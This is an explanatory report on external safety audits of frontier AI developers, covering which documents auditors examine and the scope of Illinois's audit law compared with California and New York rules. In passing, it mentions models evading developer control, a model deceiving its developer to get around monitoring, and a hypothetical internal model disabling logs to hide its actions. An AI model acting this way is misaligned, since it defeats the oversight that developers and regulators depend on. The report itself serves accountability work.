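# Which documents an external safety audit of an AI developer must examine

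## What is an external safety audit, and what documents does an AI developer publish?

An external safety audit is an examination of an AI developer by people who do not work for it and who can see records the public cannot. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety rules and whether its public statements about the safety of its models are true. Financial auditors do comparable work on company accounts. The developers concerned are those that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The severe harms at issue are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems escaping human control. Illinois enacted the first US law requiring such an audit in July 2026, but the requirement does not take effect until 2028.

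The case for audits begins with how few people know whether an AI developer follows its own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who carry out the rules know, but customers, governments and rival developers cannot tell, and often neither can the company's own board and most of its staff. Publishing more helps only so far, because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

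That last point comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the fullest definition of the practice. It describes two jobs for an auditor, both done with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The first is to verify the developer's safety and security claims, which means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, an auditor might check a reported figure for the computing power used in training. The second is to judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, including the developer's own stated policies, regulations and industry practice.

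### Audits and model evaluations

Outside groups already test AI models, which is easy to confuse with auditing. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a research organization, among the bodies that have run additional tests on its models. In a model evaluation, testers get access to a model, set it tasks and record what it does, so the results describe how that model behaved under those conditions.

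Testers may find that a model reliably refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen and still not know whether they tested the version the company released, whether employees use a copy without the safeguards, or whether anyone at the company waited for the result before approving the release. An auditor answers these questions about the company's conduct from decision records, system settings and interviews. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of treating a part as the whole an "abstraction error". They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. An auditor may also use evaluation results, or commission new tests, as evidence.

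Deeper audits can establish more. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 4, they could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, the group judged that the best existing practice was at level 1 and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

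### Compliance and adequacy

A company can follow its safety rules to the letter and still be dangerous, if the rules are weak. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of review. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether the developer follows its safety framework, the published document that holds those rules. In an adequacy review, the reviewer asks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is enough to contain the risk. (They prefer "review" to "audit" for checks against rules a company has set itself, since "compliance audit" usually refers to legal duties and an audit tends to be more formal and to give more assurance.)

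Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, provides for two kinds of external review. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm, for example, that the company published its periodic risk report within six months of the last one, that at least 200 employees received the unredacted text, and that the board got its quarterly update on complaints of noncompliance. The reviewer does not have to judge whether the risk is tolerable. That is left to a separate review of the risk reports, in which outsiders assess the strength of the reasoning and publish their disagreements. The policy requires this second review only when a report covers models past a high threshold of automated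 AI research and is too heavily redacted for an outside reader to judge its conclusions. A trust that helps oversee the company can request one at other times.

If an audit checks only compliance, a developer can make it easier to pass by promising less. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Since version 3.0, published in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. A compliance reviewer can therefore hold it only to its own plans. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments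 a company will not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both judgments seem right, and a compliance review could not settle either of them.

### What developers publish

The **safety framework** comes first because the other documents refer back to it. A developer uses it to describe the dangerous capabilities it watches for, how it tests for them, and what protections it will apply when a model has them. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with such a framework in May 2025. Developers revise their frameworks, sometimes quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. An auditor looking at a decision made in March 2026 would have to use version 3.0.

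Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the level OpenAI labels "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before the company deploys it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework after an upcoming model, Astra, came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the framework's text goes back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

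Both companies now have a second framework, written for regulators. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Each company's two frameworks overlap but are not identical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the Preparedness Framework's three tracked areas, and OpenAI warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An audit of whether a company follows its safety framework therefore needs to specify which framework it is checking.

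Not every sentence in a framework is a rule. Anthropic's policy requires it to keep a public roadmap of safety goals, but the company calls those goals ambitious targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts, so it could comply with that sentence without ever consulting one.

A developer publishes a **system card**, which some developers call a model card, when it launches a model. Anthropic says its system cards cover capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments. Its proposal for a federal law would require every large developer to publish a summary of its test procedures, results and protections when it deploys a model, and to update the summary after any substantial change to the model. The system card reports the results of testing one particular model, whereas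 a framework describes how the developer intends to test models in general.

The **transparency report** is more a legal category than a separate kind of document. California's act requires large developers to disclose certain facts about a model when they release it, but gives them some freedom in how they present them. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, a name it also uses for European purposes, and says this is the document California law calls a transparency report. It also publishes details of the same assessments in system cards "or in other reporting when a model launches". Someone searching OpenAI's site for "transparency report" might therefore miss the disclosure.

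A **risk report** is a newer type of document, and Anthropic's policy describes it most clearly. The company commits to publishing one every three to six months, regardless of when it launches models. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, plus some models used only inside the company, including any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Like system cards, risk reports cover test results, protections and evidence that the protections work. They add an argument in which Anthropic must set out how much risk remains for each type of threat after its protections, estimate the overall level of risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its practice departed from the previous report. GovAI welcomes the added openness but notes that the reports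 "still largely rely on self-reporting", since company staff draft them and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them.

**Blog posts** have no set schedule or contents, yet developers use them for some of their most consequential safety statements. OpenAI reported its handling of Astra largely through its blog. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* (September 1) concluded that it had. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) gave early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that OpenAI thinks should precede any further frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and said that OpenAI was developing a framework to codify them.

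A **launch page** markets the model to customers on the day of release. It describes what the model can do, who can get it and at what price, often with a few lines on safety and a link to the system card. Launch pages and blog posts overlap. *Path to Astra* came out before the model's general release and is mostly about safeguards, but one part covers what the changes will mean for users, as a launch page would.

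### Criteria, claim, evidence

An auditor can use a passage in three ways, and these matter more than the title of the document it comes from. The passage can supply criteria, which are the rules for judging what the company did. It can contain a claim, which the auditor can find to be true, false or misleading. Or it can be evidence for or against a claim.

The first row of Anthropic's table of protections contains a criterion for its filters. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the automated screens it built to block dangerous requests and answers. It also promises to publish updates to these measures in its risk reports. If Anthropic claims in its next risk report that the filters on its current models meet the criterion,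 an auditor would want evidence to test that claim: the results of running the same attacks against the old and new filters, the settings that determine which traffic passes through the filters, and the list of trusted customers whom Anthropic has exempted. Nearly all of this evidence is internal. The criterion is also harder to apply than it looks because it compares the new filters with an earlier product. Without the old filters, or good records of how they performed, nobody can say whether the new ones are as robust.

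Public documents can also be evidence. In the August 7 post, OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion about Astra "last night". If a rule then in force required the company to act once it could not rule out the Critical level, an auditor can use the post to determine when that obligation began.

The same document often both reports a result and explains the standard behind it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra meets the Critical threshold and explains that a model meeting it can, given suitable tools and access, discover previously unknown vulnerabilities and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, all "without a person guiding each step". The top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework instead describes a model that develops working exploits "of all severity levels" in hardened, critical, real-world systems "without human intervention".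 A model that needed human help once might meet the first wording but not the second. The post may only be a paraphrase for lay readers, but if OpenAI applies the looser wording to its next model, the post has become part of the criteria, and an auditor who read it only for its report on Astra would miss that. System cards raise the same difficulty whenever a developer uses one both to explain what a threshold means and to report whether the model meets it.

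When Anthropic describes a protection in a risk report, the description is a claim at publication and, by design, later also serves as a rule. Anthropic's policy requires the company either to keep its future practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy departures.

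## Which documents does the Illinois audit law cover?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Section 10(d) calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Taken literally, this means the auditor checks all of Section 10 and nothing else in the act. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the transparency reports and some confidential summaries for the state. It does not cover the reports that developers must file after a serious incident.

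No enforcement case has tested this interpretation of the text, because the act does not take effect until January 2027. Published summaries describe the act's scope in several incompatible ways.

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duties in Section 10 concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,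 or by evading the control of its developer or user. The audit probably does not cover parts of a framework that deal with other harms.

### What Section 10 requires

Section 10(a) requires the developer to write a safety framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. In the framework, the developer must describe its approach to ten topics:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
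2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying protections based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and protections before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the protections
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
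8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing the risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

No provision sets a minimum standard for any of the ten topics. A developer has to describe how it applies protections and then do what it described, but it chooses how strong they are. The audit therefore checks whether the developer did what it described, not whether the protections are adequate. For this reason, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest". The center also warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a vague commitment. A developer could cover all ten topics in optional "may" wording and leave the auditor with little to test.

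The audit covers any firm commitment in a developer's framework, because the act requires the developer to keep that commitment. For example, the act never mentions risk reports, but a developer violates Section 10(a) if it promises in its Illinois framework to publish one every six months and then misses the date.

The act has no rule for deciding which document counts as the framework when a company, like Anthropic or OpenAI, has both a voluntary framework and a regulatory one. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both documents could fit that definition, but Section 10(a) requires only one. A company could designate its regulatory framework for Illinois and argue that the audit does not cover its voluntary policy, including any stricter promises in it.

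Section 10(b) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and, when it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. An auditor can easily check the dates, but it is harder to judge whether a change that the company treated as minor, and so never justified, was material. At a company that revises its framework as often as Anthropic does, an auditor could have to make several such judgments in one year.

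Section 10(c) requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework for that model. These summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the California and New York laws do not contain this requirement. The developer decides in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification (topic 6). An auditor would therefore check whether any updates shipped without a new report counted as substantial modifications under the company's framework.

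A company needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty applies only when it deploys a model to third parties. The main documents for these models are the framework and the summaries required by Section 10(e). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. An auditor could compare these summaries with the staff's assessments, which the public could not do because the act exempts the summaries from the state's freedom of information law.

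Section 10 also contains the audit duty, the rules on redaction, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban may extend the audit well beyond formal documents. Because the audit duty is in the same section, the second year's auditor can check whether the company published the first year's report on time.

| Document or duty | Provision | Inside "this Section"? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, and whether the developer follows it | 10(a) | Yes |
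| Yearly review; material changes published with reasons | 10(b) | Yes |
| Transparency report, or the matching parts of a system card | 10(c) | Yes |
| Hiring of the auditor; publication of the audit report | 10(d) | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 10(e) | Yes |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | 10(f) | Yes |
| Redactions and the reasons for them | 10(g) | Yes |
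| Critical safety incident reports | 15 | No |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | 18 | No |
| Whistleblower protections | 20 | No |

### When the transparency report is a system card

Section 10(c)(4) lets a developer publish the information required in a transparency report "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card", instead of in a separate report. The law firms Cooley and Morrison Foerster mention this option in their summaries of the act, but neither discusses how it affects the audit.

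The better reading is that only the required parts of the card are in scope. The act requires certain information, which the developer may put in a larger document. Section 10(c)(5) supports this reading because it encourages developers to disclose additional information, in line with industry best practice, but does not require them to. A company that exaggerated its model's coding ability in the same card would not have broken Section 10(c).

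In practice the auditor would still have to read the whole card, partly because the required parts are not clearly separated from the rest. The "other steps" taken under the framework could be scattered across chapters on safeguards, security and monitoring. A summary can also mislead by omission. Suppose a company states in its risk summary that a model stayed below the biological threshold, and thirty pages later describes a test in which better prompting pushed the score above it. An auditor who read only the summary would have no reason to question that claim.

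The framework can widen the scope further. If a developer commits in its framework to publishing particular test results in every system card, Section 10(a) covers those results even though Section 10(c) does not require them. So the auditor reads the entire card and reports on the parts the act requires and anything else the developer committed to in its framework.

The format requirement also still applies to a developer that uses the system-card option. Under Section 10(c)(4), using a card counts as complying with paragraphs (1) and (2), which list the required information, but the machine-readable requirement is in paragraph (3). A developer that relies on a long PDF may therefore need to publish its risk summaries in a structured file as well. The act does not define "machine-readable", so a company could argue that an ordinary PDF is enough.

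### Incident reports and incident procedures

Section 15 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as tampering with model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

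The duties to report incidents are in Section 15, not Section 10, so the auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer reported on time. The audit does cover the procedures for handling incidents, because they are topic 8 of the framework. If engineers found that a model used inside the company had been disabling logs to hide what it was doing, the auditor could check whether staff classified and escalated the event as the framework requires. The auditor would have no express duty to check whether the company then told the state within 72 hours, although much of the evidence would be in the same file.

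A developer can remove this boundary by promising in its framework to report incidents to the authorities by the legal deadlines, because a late report would then violate the framework and therefore Section 10(a). The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", a term that the act neither defines nor limits to Section 10. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) includes documented escalation procedures for critical safety incidents among the controls that a developer might have.

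Section 17 gives the best argument for a wider reading. It allows the state agency to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the Illinois rules. To qualify, the federal regime must require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois act's. If the Illinois audit leaves out incident reporting, a federal regime would have to require a broader audit than Illinois does to count as equivalent. The drafters may have assumed that the Illinois audit covered incident reporting.

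Still, the wording of Section 10(d) is the stronger evidence. The subsection repeatedly uses "this Section", both in the order to audit and in the list of what the report must contain, but uses "this Act" when it describes the published materials the auditor may see. This suggests that the drafters knew the difference. Wilson Sonsini notes that the equivalent provisions in California and New York deal only with incident reporting, so the Illinois drafters may have added audits to a borrowed clause without adjusting it to fit Section 10(d), which would explain the mismatch. None of the law firms' alerts on the act discusses the mismatch. The closest, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, notes that a federal substitute must include independent audits but does not compare their scope with Section 10(d).

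### How lawyers have summarized the scope

Several law firms describe an audit of the whole act. Latham & Watkins writes that the auditor assesses compliance with "the Act's requirements". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, refers to "the Act's obligations", and Cooley refers to compliance with the act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* and Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) use similar wording. The bill's Senate sponsor does too, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, which describes audits "assessing compliance with the law". If these descriptions were exact, the auditor would also check incident reports, ownership disclosures and the treatment of whistleblowers.

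Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini instead describe an audit of the act's framework requirements. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is closest to the act's text, referring to "the section of the law relating to frontier AI frameworks". That is Section 10, headed "Frontier AI framework". The heading is misleading because the section also covers transparency reports, internal-use summaries and redaction rules. Someone who took "framework requirements" to mean only Section 10(a) would miss all of these. Wilson Sonsini's summary first describes an audit of the framework requirements and then, in the same paragraph, a report on whether the developer complied "with the law".

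Under the narrowest description, the audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights and the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary both describe it this way. In the Chicago Tribune article *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write that the auditor examines whether a company "actually did what its safety plan said". This description probably covers the largest part of the work, but it omits duties that apply whatever the framework contains, such as sending the state a summary of each internal-use assessment.

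The law firm Hooper Lundy describes audits that evaluate "model risks, safety controls, and mitigation measures". That sounds like a review of whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, or even new testing of its models, but Section 10(d) requires neither.

These are short summaries for clients and the public, and none includes an argument for its wording over the alternatives. The differences probably come more from shortening the statute than from interpreting it differently, so they are weak evidence of what it means. But a company that plans its audit from one of the narrower summaries could leave out documents that the statute covers.

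### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted version of anything the developer published under the act. The act doesn't expressly include the internal-use summaries, which go to the state and are never published. They should still count as reasonably necessary, because an auditor could hardly check compliance with Section 10(e) without them. The full risk assessments summarized in a transparency report should also count.

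In return, the developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and maintain confidentiality, and it can restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing materials. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified these protocols, the contents of the audit and the auditor's qualifications after Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state agency and the nonprofit Secure AI raised concerns.

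The listed examples all control how the auditor handles material, and none allows the company to withhold it. Based on the text, a developer can therefore require the auditor to read a risk assessment in a locked room, but cannot use a security protocol to withhold an assessment that the audit needs. The list is not exhaustive, though, so a company might argue for stricter measures.

Even the listed restrictions could weaken an audit. The lead auditor has to sign the report and describe the information reviewed, perhaps without keeping a copy of any of it. If the Attorney General questioned a finding two years later, the auditor might have few notes to support it. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Malackowski and Malackowski say every mature assurance profession has documentation that another professional can reproduce. (They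 run an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from strict standards.) Latham & Watkins advises developers to write the security protocols into the auditor's contract well in advance. At the same time, an auditor would be wise to negotiate the right to keep adequate working papers.

The act does not specify which auditing standards apply, and it does not create a license or register for auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for the trade association NetChoice that the audit requirement was "an impossible compliance obligation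 on an unrealistic timeline". A representative of TechNet, another industry group, objected in a CBS News report that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

The literal scope weakens TechNet's objection. An auditor needs no national safety standard to find that a company published a framework change after 45 days when the limit was 30, or that it carried out four internal-use assessments but sent the state only three summaries. The auditor does need judgment to decide whether a modification was material, whether a summary is fair or whether internal controls are good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves,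 which would help with these harder cases.

### The audit report and its redactions

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The report describes any material deviations, explains them and their rationale, and gives any recommendations for improvement. The act does not define "substantially" or "material", so two auditors could word their conclusions about the same lapse differently.

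The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, even when the auditor finds no deviations. This includes assessing whether the senior people responsible for "such implementation" have been designated and have real power. According to DLA Piper, the phrase appears to mean implementation of the framework, though the sentence does not say so. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether these people have enough authority and resources, and suggests that companies might appoint a chief AI safety officer or give a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk.

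The rest of the report describes the personnel involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, the methodology, and "the nature of the information reviewed". The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The description of the information reviewed is the most useful of these for judging scope, because outsiders could learn from it whether the auditor read full test results or only the company's summaries.

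Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed" plus five years. Since the audit covers the company and not a single model, the developer may have to keep every report until five years after it withdraws its last frontier model.

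State officials are therefore in much the same position as the public. They can request the report, but Section 10(d) gives them access "with redactions". DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says developers share full reports with the state, but the law's text does not support this. Section 15 does exempt unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public records requests, along with any auditors' working papers they hold. The legislature evidently expected that officials might obtain these documents, perhaps through an investigation or from a company that volunteered them. By contrast, a 2024 California proposal, summarized in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted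 report on request.

Section 10(g) allows a developer to redact documents it publishes to comply with Section 10 only when the redaction is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

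An auditor can test this by comparing the published text with the original. If a company cited trade secrets to remove a sentence reporting that a safeguard had failed, the auditor could ask what commercial secret the sentence contained. A bill in the New York State Senate would expressly require a verifier to assess redactions. In Illinois, the duty follows from the redaction rule's placement in Section 10. However, the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so those redactions may go unchecked by anyone outside the company until the following year's audit.

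### Dates and penalties

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Within Section 10, only the framework and audit duties start later, on January 1, 2028. If a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date, or shortly before it, its audit duty begins 90 days after it qualifies. Under the act's text, transparency reports and internal-use summaries are due from 2027. The risk summaries in a transparency report are a partial exception, because they cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. Wilson Sonsini describes the two start dates correctly, but Cooley wrongly gives 2028 for the whole act, McDermott gives it for transparency reporting, and the National Law Review gives it for incident reporting too.

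The act does not state what period an audit must cover or when the first one must finish. An auditor hired in January 2028 would have only weeks of legally required compliance with the framework to examine, but perhaps a full year of transparency reports. It is unclear whether the first audit covers those reports. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This would at least show which records are missing.

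Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for civil penalties. Depending on severity, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer can face a penalty for failing to have the audit done, publish a compliant document, report an incident, or follow its own framework.

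An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, but the lapses it describes may be. Cooley warns clients that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A company that heeds this warning has a reason to limit the audit's scope and redact heavily.

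## What do other laws and agreements put before an outside reviewer?

From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to compare what a developer publishes with the company's own records. As of December 2026, no other US state appears to have enacted this requirement. California and New York require developers to publish much the same documents but do not require an outside check of them. In the EU, a regulator receives fuller, confidential versions and may investigate but does not have to. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would work with an outside auditor, but they did not name any documents for the auditor to read.

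Suppose a developer reports in its system card that a new model stayed below the company's threshold for helping with biological weapons. The test scores, transcripts and staff discussions behind that claim are inside the company. Who may see them, and whether anyone must examine them, depends on which law or agreement applies.

### California and New York: publication without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect the following January. Illinois copied much of its structure, so most of the documents are the same. Like the Illinois law, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists the topics the framework must cover, which closely match those in Illinois.

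The second public document is the transparency report, with much the same contents as in Illinois. California's act requires only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A smaller company that trains a big enough model can publish only the basic facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) instead present the summaries as a duty of every frontier developer.

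SB 53 requires a developer to explain its approach to outside evaluators in its framework and to disclose how much they took part in assessing a model. It does not require the developer to use any, so a company that used none can comply by reporting that.

Developers give the state two more kinds of document in confidence. They must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the office.

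The office reviews the incident reports, but the act does not require it to check a company's account against the company's logs. The office also receives summaries of internal-use assessments rather than the assessments themselves. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation and could obtain internal records in an investigation, but something would have to prompt the investigation, most likely an incident or an employee complaint. In the biological example, a wrong summary could go uncorrected for years if nobody inside the company objected.

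New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers will have to publish a framework and disclosures about each model, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whose experience examining banks and insurers could help it question developers about their records. The act does not require an independent audit. A separate State Senate bill would have a verifier assess redactions.

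AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws are similar on those points, but Illinois differs from the other two on the audit.

### The Carnegie study on verifying SB 53 disclosures

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why California began with disclosure. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on the companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

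The study, published on November 10, recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also identifies choices the state must make early, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

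The level of detail in a developer's framework matters most for verification. If the developer writes only that it "assesses biological risk before deployment", a reviewer can confirm little more than that some assessment took place. If it names the tests, the passing score and the person who decides, the reviewer can check each of them. California could make later audits more useful by insisting on specific frameworks now, even without an audit law.

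The study overstates what SB 53 does when it describes the approach as empowering government bodies to verify industry claims. The act gives officials reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but it gives them no routine right to inspect test records and no staff to do so. The study's call for a stronger assessment ecosystem suggests an awareness of this gap.

Some of the contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. They did the work before these moves, so this calls for only mild caution.

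### California's two audit laws

Two more bills became law in California on September 9, 2026. They begin to create a market for auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a state designation for expert reviewers, called independent verification organizations. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements and selection criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical skill, and is independent of the companies it reviews. A company may pay its reviewer market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

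Under Section 8898.4, SB 813 does not require any developer to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

The law gives developers one incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could therefore cite a favorable audit in its defense, though presumably the plaintiff could also use an unfavorable audit as evidence.

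SB 813 does not list any documents that a reviewer must examine, and it creates no right of access to a developer's records. Each designated organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance, funding and application details, but it need not report what it found at any developer. Lawmakers could therefore learn how a reviewer tests for biological risk without learning whether any company's claim about that risk was true.

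AB 1405 is stricter about how an auditor works. It covers any audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI developer needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without joining a public registry, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A check of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably qualify, because SB 53 legally requires the developer to follow it. A contract to test how well a model answers questions about pathogens might not, because the testers would examine the model and not the company's controls.

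A registered auditor must give the client a report with several required parts:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company implemented and adhered to its internal safety standards and protocols, so far as these are within the scope
- the limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
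- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

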